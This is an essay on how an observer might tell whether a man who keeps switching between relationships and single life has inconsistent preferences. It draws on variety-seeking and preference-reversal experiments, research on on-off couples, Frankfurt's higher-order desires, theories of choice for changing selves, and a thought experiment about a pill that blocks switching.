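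The experiment tested some sensible reasons to plan for variety, such as being unsure what you like and wanting to spread the risk, or wanting to learn about the alternatives. Students who had tasted all six snacks before choosing planned as much variety as anyone else. Students who knew they would get samples immediately afterwards planned only slightly less, and that difference could easily be chance. Reminding the students who chose week by week what they had eaten last time made no real difference, so forgetting does not seem to explain why they chose less variety. Some of the planned variety may still have been a way to spread the risk, because tasting a snack does not tell people what they will feel like eating in two weeks.

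Read and Loewenstein think people mainly make two mistakes. They treat a set of choices as a package that ought to be balanced, and they underestimate how much time will pass between snacks. A second chocolate bar is unappealing right after the first, but a week later it is as appealing as the first one was. Among students who planned to have one snack twice and another once, 65% put the other snack in the middle, as if they needed a break from their favourite. Only 28% of those who chose week by week ended up with that order. People make the same mistake when they predict how much they will enjoy something. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell, people who ate yogurt every day for a week expected to like it much less by the end, but they liked it more on the seventh day than on the first.

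Two recent replication projects concern related effects. *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (Peer Community In, 2022) is an approved plan to repeat three studies of how the grouping of options affects how people spread their choices. *The Offer Framing Effect*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2024 attempt to reproduce a finding about variety in single and bundled offers. Neither project tests Simonson's result, which Read and Loewenstein reproduced.

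The man makes his real choices one at a time, so planning for too much variety does not explain his moves. But it is a reason to doubt his answers when an observer lays out several ten-year histories and asks which he would choose. On paper, ten years with one person can look like ten helpings of the same dinner, and he may pick a varied history because he forgets how much time passes between helpings. This is another reason to include the dull parts of each history.

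He may make a similar mistake about the relationship he is in. O'Brien (2019) argues that people sometimes avoid repeating an experience they would still enjoy because they assume it has nothing left to offer. Someone who leaves every relationship at the first sign of boredom never finds out whether the boredom would have passed.

### Couples who part and reunite

Research on real relationships has focused on people who leave a partner and then return to the same one, which researchers call cycling. The man may have a different partner each time, so the findings apply to him only by analogy.

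Breaking up and reuniting is common. In *It's Complicated*, Vennum, Lindstrom and colleagues (2014) found that more than a third of cohabiting couples and a fifth of married ones had done so, in a nationally representative American sample of 323 cohabiting and 752 married couples. These couples were less satisfied with their relationships and less sure of their future, and couples who had parted once were more likely to part again. Vennum and colleagues also cite earlier research in which about a third of young adults who separated from a spouse reconciled, and half of those separated again within three years.

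Distress follows the same pattern. Monk, Ogolsky and Maniotes (2022), in *On–Off Relationship Instability and Distress Over Time in Same‐ and Different‐Sex Relationships*, followed 545 people for 15 months and found that cycling was associated with symptoms of depression and anxiety, and with changes in those symptoms over time. About 34% of the participants had broken up and reunited with their partner at least once, according to the Association of American Universities. Dolan (2026), in *New research links on-again, off-again relationships to increased psychological and physical symptoms*, reports on four newer surveys by René Dailey, Amber Vennum and Kale Monk. In one survey of 283 students, those who had cycled reported more stress from the relationship itself, and students with more of this stress had more psychological and physical complaints. In another, of 306 people in on-off relationships,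 those who had been through more break-ups reported more stress.

When researchers ask people why they went back to an ex, the most common answer is that they still had feelings for them. Some people drift back because it is easy and they want company until they meet someone else. Others want a relationship at different times from their partner, or live too far away for part of the year. Some couples use the time apart to change something, agree on new rules, and get back together on purpose. Of all on-off couples, these report the best relationships. Researchers can't see this difference if they put everyone who has ever reunited into one group.

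None of this shows that parting and reuniting makes people unhappy, because troubled couples may both part more and suffer more. Suppose there are 100 troubled couples and 100 calm ones. The troubled couples have a distress score of 8 and the calm ones a score of 3, whatever they do. If 60 of the troubled couples and 10 of the calm ones part and reunite, the averages are

couples who reunited: (60 × 8 + 10 × 3) / 70 ≈ 7.3

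couples who never parted: (40 × 8 + 90 × 3) / 130 ≈ 4.5

In this example, parting seems to add nearly three points of distress but actually adds none. Following people for 15 months would not remove the problem if the trouble between them lasted just as long. Distress may also lead to switching. The British Psychological Society points out that people who already feel distressed may go back to a relationship to feel better.

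Even a perfect survey of this kind would only compare on-off couples with other couples. To find out whether switching serves a person, we need to compare their life with the life they would have had if they had stayed, which might mean more quarrels for a couple who already quarrel every week. Vennum and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship, but someone who wants alternation might be very pleased with their life as a whole even if they are lukewarm about every relationship in it.

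### What happiness leaves out

Even if better evidence showed that the man is less happy than he would be if he settled, that might not make him irrational. The commenter in *Against utility functions* who introduced him considered the view that the couple who undress and dress again are rational because they enjoy it, while the man is irrational because he doesn't. The commenter rejected this view because people care about things besides happiness and pleasure.

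Research on variety gives some examples of these other things. Keinan and Kivetz (2010), in *Productivity Orientation*, propose that some people collect unusual experiences to build up an "experiential CV". Ariely's *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings* found that people at the same restaurant table order a wider range of dishes than chance would predict, partly to learn about new things and partly to appear distinctive. The paper's subtitle describes the result as a road "less enjoyed". The man might similarly want to have known several people well, or to have proved that he can live alone. A lower score for daily enjoyment would then reflect a trade-off that he may think is worthwhile.

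The objection is a good one, but the measurements are still useful because many people switch to be happier. If the man says he left because he was miserable and expected to feel better, his mood afterwards is evidence about whether he is getting what he wants. Happiness is then his own standard, so an observer who applies it is not imposing a view of how to live. If he says he left for the sake of his independence, his mood shows how much happiness he gives up for it, and the observer has to accept that he may know this and still want to be independent.

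The same distinction helps when he remembers a year differently from how he rated it at the time. If he says "I was happy that year", he is making a claim about the past, which his ratings may contradict. But he can say "I'm glad I had that year" even if he was cold, broke and lonely for most of it, because that is a judgement about his life.

### Compare what he expected with what he got

His forecasts are the best thing to check, because his own later experience can show they were wrong, whatever he values. Before each move, he should write down how he expects to feel after one month and after six, both if he goes and if he stays. Suppose he expects his days alone to be an 8 out of 10 and they turn out to be a 5. If this happens after four moves, and he makes a similar mistake about relationships whenever he is single, he is overestimating whichever life he doesn't have.

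He should forecast his feelings, not his future choices. Read and Loewenstein asked one group of students to predict which snacks they would choose in later weeks. The students predicted an average of 1.90 different snacks and went on to choose 1.94. The researchers suspect that the predictions had turned into plans. A man who writes down that he will be single again by March may likewise leave his partner to make the prediction come true.

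Timing can also mislead him. Suppose his mood in a relationship varies randomly between 4 and 8, averaging 6, and his mood living alone is a steady 6. If he always leaves at 4, he will soon feel two points better and credit the break-up, though he would probably have recovered as much by waiting. The observer should therefore compare his mood over whole stays, and look especially at times when he wanted to leave but something delayed him, such as a lease or an illness. Those periods are the closest his record comes to showing what staying would have been like.

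A run of bad forecasts would show that he has false beliefs, as Colin does, but not that his preferences are irrational. Accurate forecasts would not show that his preferences are rational either, since he might know exactly how a life will feel and still accept it when it is described as freedom and refuse it when it is described as loneliness. But his response to the figures can help explain why he moves. If he stops moving after seeing them, his bad forecasts were probably the reason he moved. If he believes them and still moves, he has some other reason, and the observer will have to ask him what it is.

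## Ask whether the person stands by the switching

One of the two quick answers in the LessWrong thread was to talk to the man. The commenter who gave it thought a man who wants to alternate will say so matter-of-factly. If you press him for a reason, he will either give one that makes sense or be comfortable without one. A man in conflict will probably say he dislikes the pattern. If he defends it, he will sound as if he is trying to convince you, and he will turn hostile when your questions get close to an inconsistency he doesn't want you to find.

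The commenter is right not to insist on a reason, since few people can say why they like the sea. But much of this test depends on the man's manner, which is weak evidence.

### Calm and hostility

People can calmly explain choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographs of faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. People usually missed the swap and explained why they had picked the face in front of them. A man who has left six partners has had years to practise his explanation, and it may sound reasonable even if it was never true. He may also be calm because he has given up on anything better, like Elster's fox with the grapes.

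Hostility is just as hard to read. People who ask a man why he keeps leaving his partners usually think he should stop, and he may be reacting to their disapproval. One check is to ask him, in the same tone, about another unusual habit that he plainly enjoys, such as living without a car. If he is equally prickly about that, his hostility is little evidence of how he feels about leaving. It also helps if the questions come from someone with no stake in the answer, rather than his mother or a former partner.

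Even if the man admits that he hates the pattern, we should ask what he hates about it. Ruth does best by alternating between her flat and her cottage, but she could truthfully say that she hates packing. The man may likewise hate the break-ups and still want both lives.

Suppose 70% of men who want alternation stay calm under questioning, and so do 40% of men in conflict. An observer who starts with even odds and meets a calm man should put the chance that he wants alternation at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%, so calm is some evidence but far from conclusive.

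### Wanting to have a want

The commenter's test is about whether the man sides with the desires he acts on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of this in 1971. He pointed out that people have desires about their desires, and that these come in different strengths. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that she can understand her patients, without wanting the craving to move her to take any. Frankfurt reserved the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, which is a meta-preference about which preference to act on.

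Frankfurt imagined three addicts who take the same drug. The unwilling addict craves it but also wants to resist, and would rather act on the second desire. The willing addict is glad to act on the craving. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which desire he acts on and follows whichever is stronger.

The man could be like any of them when he packs his bags. He may wish he could make himself stay, be glad he is going, or never have thought about it. If he has never thought about it, he may make up an answer on the spot when the observer asks whether he stands by the pattern.

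In 1975, Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. People can have conflicting desires at that level too. The man may want his love of freedom to win and also want his wish for closeness to win, which leaves the conflict unresolved. The higher desire also isn't always the more considered one. A man whose parents taught him that adults settle down may wish that he didn't long for freedom, and might drop that wish if he thought about where it came from. The Alignment Forum essay would use meta-preferences to determine which of his wants are the true ones, but his meta-preferences may be too conflicted or unexamined for that.

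Frankfurt saw that such conflicts could arise, and thought a person could end them by committing decisively to one desire. In later work he relied more on satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire if, having considered it, he has no urge to change how things stand. Being satisfied doesn't require a further desire, so the account avoids an endless series of higher desires.

An observer can also judge whether the man is satisfied by what he does. If he claims to be happy with the pattern but sees a therapist about it and resolves every January to break it, he isn't satisfied. If he makes no such effort, that is weaker evidence that he is satisfied, because he may have tried for years and stopped.

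### From Savage's correction to Slovic and Tversky

Economists and psychologists use a more controlled way to find out what people stand by. They show people two of their own conflicting choices and see what they do about the conflict.

The method goes back to an embarrassment. In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave some hypothetical gambles to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose answers broke a rule of Savage's own theory. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

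| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| Second choice, safe | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery you take, so they shouldn't affect your decision, and the two choices are otherwise identical. Allais thought the pattern was reasonable, because only the first choice offers a certain million. Savage thought it over, changed his answer, and said he had corrected an error.

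In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. Those who broke the rule then read an argument for Savage's position, and those who kept it read an argument for Allais's. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the rule remained the most common pattern.

Humphrey and Kruse recently repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. Sixty of them broke the rule before reading an argument, and 61 afterwards, but they were not all the same people. Of the 60 who read Savage's argument, 32 came to agree with it. Of the 87 who read the argument for Allais, 31 moved to his pattern. At first, only about half the violations were of the kind Allais defended. In the rest, people took the risky lottery first and then the safe one, a pattern for which nobody has a good argument. By the end, 50 of the 61 violations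 were of the kind Allais defended.

So people mostly dropped the inconsistencies nobody could justify, and kept or adopted the one that came with a reason. The man will probably respond similarly when questioned. If he hears only the case for settling down, he may agree with it, but he might have agreed just as readily with the case for alternation.

### Asking students to reconsider

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways. One question might show a plan as a tree of successive gambles, and another might list the final sums with their probabilities. When a student's choices differed, the researchers put both on one screen and, without offering any arguments, asked whether the situations were "different enough that it makes sense to have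 different choices". The student could then change either choice, both or neither. If some choices formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the student could rank the options or tick a box to decline.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and did it all again. Their choices contained 38% of the possible circles at the start and 5% by the end of the second session. Other inconsistencies fell from 22% to 8%.

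One type of inconsistency did not decline, with a rate of about 14% at both the start and the end. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe alternative or had just found themselves at that point. Perhaps they stood by the difference, much as Maurice stands by his view that staying at home is worse when he could have gone mountaineering. If the man says being single feels different when he has given someone up for it, an observer shouldn't assume he would take this back on reflection.

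When students changed a choice, 46% of their explanations were that they had made a mistake, and 38% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation is a problem for anyone trying to find a preference the person already had. A long conversation about the man's love life could also change what he wants from it.

### Mistakes by the person's own standard

Students who revise a choice may not care about consistency in general. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore began by asking 110 people, mostly students in Ohio, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity. If a participant selected it and chose lottery A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. If she hadn't selected the rule, she would make that last choice herself. Any of these decisions could determine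 her payment.

People may agree to a rule only because a researcher shows it to them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed participants the opposite of each rule as a control. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should get C over A. On average, about 85% of participants selected each real rule and about 10% selected each opposite. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%.

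The participants then chose between lotteries that had led people in earlier experiments to break such rules. Wanting a rule didn't help them follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Finally, the researchers showed each participant the rules she had selected and then broken, next to the choices that broke them. For each one, she could change her choices, give up the rule, do both or change nothing.

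| Rule | Times broken | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left both alone | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Removing an option you didn't choose makes no difference | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Swapping a part that both lotteries share makes no difference | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
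| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one makes no difference | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Take the lottery with better odds of a high prize, wherever you set the bar | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

When the rule was transitivity, participants changed their choices to fit it in 27 of the 41 cases and gave it up in only two. When the rule was the opposite of transitivity, they gave it up in 11 of 22 cases and never changed their choices to fit it. On the face of it, people who choose in circles regard this as a mistake once they see it.

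*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time and adjusted for some participants contributing many more cases than others. For two rules, transitivity and the rule about removing an option, participants were still clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite. There was no reliable difference for the other four, though so few people had selected the opposite of "choose the same way every time" that the comparison for that rule could hardly have shown one.

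Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people. It covered only the rule about removing an option, because too few people select and break the opposite of transitivity to allow a comparison. Participants who had selected and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real but much smaller than in Ohio. Also, 51% of participants had selected the opposite rule, so many may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

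The case for transitivity therefore still rests on those 41 violations. Bayle and colleagues also point out that in two of the three sets of transitivity questions, one lottery was clearly better than the others. Someone who chose in a circle there was probably not paying attention, and people are happy to correct such slips. We can learn little from those corrections about people like Fred, who has a reason for every step of his circle from pizza to saltimbocca.

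### When people have a reason to be inconsistent

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio design favoured the rules. Next to an absurd opposite, any sensible rule looks good, and nothing in the lotteries suggested why a person might want to break one. They dropped the opposites and used lotteries in which a choice could lead to regret, such as these:

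| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

The same draw decides all three lotteries, so a person who picks one finds out what the others would have paid. She might choose Y over X to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose Z over Y to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z to avoid missing the €24. When earlier researchers offered 100 people a version with smaller prizes, 21 made all three of these choices. Regret explains this circle of choices only if a person minds some regrets more than others, since choosing Y over X also risks getting €14 instead of €24.

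In the main experiment, 237 students in Bonn said which rules they wanted, made their choices, and then reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the student ended up wanting the rule and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up not wanting the rule and still broke it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional, and for transitivity it was 73%.

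The disagreement with the Ohio results comes partly from who gets counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only the rules they had selected, so someone who rejected transitivity never had a chance to stand by her circular choices. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data the same way, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%.

Their own measure may be biased in the opposite direction. A student who turned down a rule would make the choice herself, and some people like to choose for themselves even if they have nothing against the rule. Some students may also have left their choices unchanged because they were tired. But in 29% of the intentional cases, the student changed her mind about the rule after seeing her choices, which tiredness doesn't explain.

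The two experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. People correct circles they fell into by accident, but many keep circles they can see a reason for. An observer can't assume which of these describes the man.

### A change of mind or a wish to look consistent

People who change an answer under questioning may only want to avoid looking foolish. As one check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. The returning students changed only 2% of these pairs, compared with 46% of those that conflicted, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider. But this doesn't rule out pressure, because seeing two conflicting choices on a screen hints that something is wrong.

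Asking people whether they felt pressure isn't much use either, because those who want to please a researcher may not want to admit it. Students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted in about 1% of the cases where they changed a choice, and in 3% of the cases where they kept both choices.

The second session, a few weeks later, was a better test, because students who were merely making their answers consistent could have done so differently each time. Their final choices in the two sessions agreed 72% of the time, compared with 68% for their first, unrevised choices. Reconsidering brought them a little closer to lasting preferences, but four percentage points is a modest gain for two long sessions.

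Tiredness can also hide a change of mind. In a version of the Ohio experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% unresolved the first time a rule came up and 65% the last time. So an observer will probably learn more from two or three carefully chosen pairs of decisions than from the man's entire history.

### What to ask the man

An observer could adapt these methods as follows.

1. Before mentioning his history, ask what rule he would like to follow. He might say that he should stay with anyone he has been happy with for a year, or that nobody should have to live the same way for ever. Ask him about the opposite rule too, in case he agrees with everything.
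2. Put two of his decisions side by side. "You left in March because you wanted your evenings to yourself. In November you had them, and you went looking for someone. Were the situations different enough for both decisions to make sense?"
3. If he says no, ask which decision he would change, and make it clear that he may change neither or give up his rule instead.
4. Ask the same question about two decisions that agree, such as two break-ups after similar quarrels. If he disowns one of those as well, he may just be disowning whatever comes up.
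5. Give him the best case for alternating and the best case for settling down, and ask what is wrong with each.
6. Come back in a few weeks and ask about a different pair of decisions.

The side-by-side question is particularly useful if he accepts single life when it is called freedom and refuses it when it is called loneliness. The observer can show him both answers. He may say he pictured different lives, one with friends nearby and one without, in which case the observer should describe the options more fully. If he says he meant the same life both times, picks one answer, and gives the same one next month under either description, he has corrected a mistake by his own standard. If he agrees that he meant the same life but keeps giving both answers, that is about as clear a sign of inconsistent preferences as a conversation can provide.

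The person's reasons matter more than his manner. A considered change of mind should also affect decisions that nobody has discussed with him. If he concludes that he left one partner only because he was bored that month, he should be able to say which of his other break-ups were like that and which weren't. Someone who only wants to end the conversation will agree about that case and have nothing to add about the others.

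### When the answer depends on when you ask

All this assumes that the man gives much the same answer whenever somebody asks. But he may regret his freedom while single and his relationship while in one, even if he reflects carefully both times. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist discusses almost the same problem. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that you will prefer being unmarried if you marry and being married if you don't. Whose judgement should count?

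Suppose the man rates three possible futures out of 10:

| When asked | Always single | Always in a relationship | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| While single | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| While in a relationship | 8 | 3 | 6 |

If only his present judgement counts, he should settle down with someone when he is single and live alone when he is in a relationship. He will follow that advice until his judgement changes, which is how he came to keep switching between the two.

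Bykvist argues that what you prudentially ought to do doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. The two 8s then don't count, because the man gives each to a life he isn't leading. He would rate staying single or staying in a relationship at 3 while doing it, and he would rate alternating at 6 throughout. On these figures he should alternate, although it is never his first choice.

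One worry about this approach is that living a certain way can change what people want. A man who stayed single for 20 years might come to rate being single 9 only because he has forgotten what he was missing.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person at different times rather like a group that has to decide together, and recommends a weighted average of what the different selves want. In a simple version, the man's view while single gets weight w and his view while in a relationship gets the rest, 1 − w:

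always single = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

always in a relationship = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

alternating = 6

Alternating is best if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, he should settle into the life that the more heavily weighted self longs for. The arithmetic assumes that an 8 means the same in both states. This is hard to establish, since a lonely man may use the top of the scale more freely than a contented one. Someone also has to choose the weights. Weighting each view by the time he spends in that state seems fair, but it would require a man who has been single for most of his life to give most weight to the view that he shouldn't be single.

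The legal scholar Cass Sunstein faces a similar difficulty over nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. He and Richard Thaler want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works when people already have a clear preference or want help with self-control, but Sunstein accepts that it doesn't pick out one answer when their later judgement depends on which way somebody nudged them. The usual example is a person who would be content with either outcome. The man, by contrast, would say that a helpful friend had chosen wrongly whichever life the friend steered him towards.

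These proposals are about what the man should do when he has two judgements. An observer can't use any of them to tell which judgement is the true one, so it would be a mistake to treat the view the man happens to hold on the day of the interview as his endorsed preference and the other as a lapse.

### Undecided rather than mistaken

He may also have no settled view. Sandmann proposed in 2023 that cycling between options shows indecision rather than error. Sen said that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. They may then go by whatever matters most to them at that moment, so their answers can form a circle even though they never ranked the options that way.

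The Cornell students provide some evidence for this. The returning students refused to rank the options in 160 of 591 circles. In 46% of those refusals they said they didn't know which option they preferred, and in another 14% they said ranking them was too hard. They said the options were all equally good in only 15%. Some students may have been too tired to work it out, but hardly any of these answers look like a defense of the circle.

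Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime who couldn't decide whether to stay with his mother, who had only him, or leave to join the Free French. Suppose he can't rank the two, decides to stay, and after a month sets off to join the army. Halfway there he turns back. He never chooses something he thinks worse, so it is hard to fault any single step. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that by shuffling between options he can't rank, the student fails to govern his own life over time. If he cares about governing it, he has a reason to stick to a decision even though the other option was no worse.

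The man might not accept that as a criticism, because some people don't mind a life without much of a plan. But shuffling can also keep him from getting things he does care about. The student ends up neither looking after his mother nor fighting. The man at least gets some years of each life, and if what he values in them comes quickly, such as the excitement of a new relationship or the quiet of an empty flat, he may lose very little by shuffling. But if he wants children, or a partner who has known him for 20 years, he can keep shuffling and never have them, without ever deciding against it.

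Indecision should sound different from both of the attitudes that the LessWrong commenter described. If you ask an undecided man whether he stands by the pattern, he won't defend it or name a life he would rather have. He may say that he left because the lease was up. Unlike a man who wants alternation, he wouldn't miss the switching if he made up his mind.

### Ask in both states, and about the whole pattern

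As with the whole-history test, the observer should interview the man in both states, preferably in the middle of a stay, when he is neither newly in love nor about to leave. Each time, the observer should ask which state he would like to be in next and, separately, what he thinks of a life that keeps moving between the two.

If a person gives different answers at different times about which state he wants next, that shows very little, because someone who wants alternation will do the same. His view of the whole pattern should be steadier. A man who longs for company in March and solitude in November, but says both times that he would like to keep having each in turn, stands by his switching. If he rejects the pattern both times and wants the same settled life instead, he doesn't stand by it, even if he keeps switching.

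Suppose he approves of the pattern while he is single and rejects it while he is in a relationship. He has no endorsed preference about it yet, though that alone doesn't make him irrational. The next step is to show him what he said last time and ask what he makes of it. He may point to something he had forgotten or not known, such as how long the Sundays felt. If he still takes that into account when his circumstances change, his two views may converge. If he can only say that he was a fool in March, then next March he will probably say he was a fool in November.

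Interviewing the man once while he is single and once while he is in a relationship isn't enough to show that his relationship status changes his opinion of the pattern. The volunteers who chose between lotteries often changed their answers within an afternoon, though nothing in their lives had changed. If the man's opinion varies as much from month to month within one relationship as it does between being single and being with someone, his relationship status doesn't explain the change, and he is more likely to be undecided.

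## Ask what would happen if the switching were stopped

The other quick answer in the LessWrong thread was to ask whether the man would take a pill that stopped him from switching. In an interview, he can approve of his pattern without ever having pictured life without it, but the offer of a pill makes him compare the two.

### The argument in the thread

The commenter who introduced the pill thought the man was inconsistent. If he can switch as often as he likes, the commenter argued, he won't look back happily on it, and if he is offered a pill that stops him from switching, he may well take it. He would then be choosing both to switch and to be unable to switch, which the commenter called a contradiction.

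A second commenter asked what the pill would do. It might be a blocking pill, which stops him from switching but leaves his preferences as they were. He would then stay single for ever if he took it while single, or stay in his current relationship for ever if he took it while in one. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if he disliked both prospects and refused.

Or it might be a pill that changes his preferences so that he no longer wants to switch. He might be happier afterwards, but the second commenter thought this wouldn't show that he had been irrational. A pill that made him like everything more would also leave him better off, and it would do the same for someone whose preferences had nothing wrong with them. If someone's behaviour is irrational, the commenter argued, they should be able to make themselves better off by changing the behaviour alone.

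The first commenter agreed that being stuck forever in one relationship, or out of all of them, would be bad for anyone, but thought a better way to help the man would be to let him enter only good relationships and leave only bad ones, and to keep him from being miserable about his lack of options. The second commenter replied that controlling his misery would either change his preferences or give him a new option, and asked whether a test of rationality shouldn't hold his preferences and options fixed.

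### Whether irrational behaviour can always be improved

A man who bails out a leaking boat with a teaspoon while a bucket lies beside him is behaving irrationally. He could do better with the same wants and the same equipment, as the second commenter's principle requires. But if someone takes away the spoon and he does nothing instead, he sinks. So the second commenter's other claim, that forcing someone to stop behaving irrationally should make them better off, is false. Similarly, the man with two lives may be switching too often, or at the wrong moments, and still be worse off if he stopped switching altogether.

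Someone can miss a better option without being irrational. A person who carries an umbrella through a dry day could have done better by leaving it at home, but it wasn't irrational to take it. An observer therefore has to ask whether the man could have found the better course with what he knew at the time.

Circular preferences cause a different problem. The job candidate in the money pump would do better to keep contract A than to pay $60 and end up with A anyway, so the principle is right about her trades. But whichever contract she keeps, there is another she likes better. If she looked only one trade ahead, she would refuse a blocking pill at every point in the circle. Her refusal would then result from her inconsistent preferences, which is the opposite of what the second commenter would infer from it.

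The man who accepts single life when it is described as freedom and rejects it when it is described as loneliness may not give a stable answer about the pill. An observer can check by describing the pill to him once as letting him settle down and once as trapping him. If he agrees that both descriptions fit the same pill but accepts it only under the first, his answer doesn't show which life he prefers.

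It is also hard to hold someone's options fixed, because some of them are mental. The first commenter described someone with a broken foot who can't get an X-ray until the next day. It might be sensible to get some writing done in the meantime, but only a person who can put the pain aside is able to do that. Similarly, the man may be unable to enjoy an evening with his partner while he is longing to be alone. If an observer assumes he could just stop longing, nearly everything he does will look like a mistake.

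### Ruth and Colin are offered the pill

Ruth averages 6 a day by moving between her flat and her cottage every two days. If she took a blocking pill on arriving at the cottage, the cottage would go stale. Her average would fall to 2.5 a day after ten days and about 0.8 after thirty, and would keep falling towards 0, so she is right to refuse the pill.

Colin averages 1 a day, and the pill would give him 3 a day wherever he was. But he wrongly believes that one more move would bring him 10 a day, so he sees the pill as a loss of 7 a day and refuses it as firmly as Ruth does.

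Someone who refuses to stop switching prefers the future they expect if they are free to move over the one they expect if they stay put. That doesn't prove they want alternation, because people who want whatever they lack would probably refuse in both states too, even if switching leaves them no better off.

The observer can learn more by choosing when to ask. If Colin takes two days to become disappointed, he will accept the pill on the day he arrives, because he thinks he has found a place worth 10 a day and has no plans to leave. Ruth refuses it even on the day she arrives, because she knows the cottage won't stay fresh. A man who would happily take the pill in the first month of every relationship but is horrified by it in the second year is forecasting badly. He may still gain from alternating, because someone whose two lives do go stale may forget this every time he falls in love.

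The observer could also change the pill so that it allows one more move and then no more. Colin would accept this even while packing his bags, because he thinks one move is all he needs. He would also no longer have to spend his life in whatever situation he is in when offered the pill. Ruth would give up 4, get at most 25 from the other place, and then have nothing.

Accepting a blocking pill suggests, but doesn't prove, that a person expects to act against their own judgement. If Colin learned what both places were worth, he would stay where he was and wouldn't need a pill. So if the man knows what staying is like, prefers it, and still wants something to stop him from leaving, he probably expects to do something he disapproves of. But he might also want the pill because his partner is unwilling to buy a house with someone who is free to leave, or because he is tired of deciding.

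### How to word the question

Much of the second commenter's argument depends on the words "for ever". People would refuse a pill that kept them awake or asleep for ever, but they might accept one that kept them awake until the end of a long drive. The observer should therefore say how long the pill lasts. If Ruth has just got off the train, a three-day pill makes no difference to what she collects, because she gets 21 if she stays and 21 if she moves after two days (16 − 4 + 9). Over thirty days she would get 25 with the pill and about 180 without it. The period should cover several of the person's usual stays, so for a man who moves every two years it might be six or eight years.

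The observer should also say exactly what the pill blocks. A pill that stops the man from leaving any partner also stops him from leaving a cruel one, and he could refuse it for that reason alone. He needs to know what he can still do, such as keep his own flat or spend weekends apart. The observer should also remind him that a blocking pill doesn't remove the wish to leave, so he may have to live with that wish for years. If he has kept a record of how he expected to feel and how he actually felt, he should read it first. While he is in a relationship, the question might be:

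"For the next six years, you can't end a relationship just because you are restless. You can still leave if she treats you badly, she can leave you, and you can keep your own flat. Here is how you felt the last few times you stayed longer than you wanted to. Would you take the pill?"

While he is single, he should be asked whether he would take a pill that keeps him from starting a relationship, because his view of settling down may differ between the two states. He should also consider a pill that only halves how often he switches. If he would take that one but refuse to stop completely, he may want alternation, but less of it than he has now.

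### Changing the preferences instead

We can check the second commenter's objection to preference-changing pills with Ruth's case. Suppose a pill made every day in either place worth 5 more to her. Her average would rise from 6 to 11 a day, but she would still do best by moving every two days. So the pill would help her a great deal whether or not she should be moving.

A pill that removed only her wish to move could also help her. If it kept each place as fresh as when she arrives, she could stay at the cottage, get 10 a day and never pack again. She would have good reason to take it, even though her present preferences are not irrational. So even if the man accepts a preference-changing pill, he may only be saying that other tastes would be easier to satisfy.

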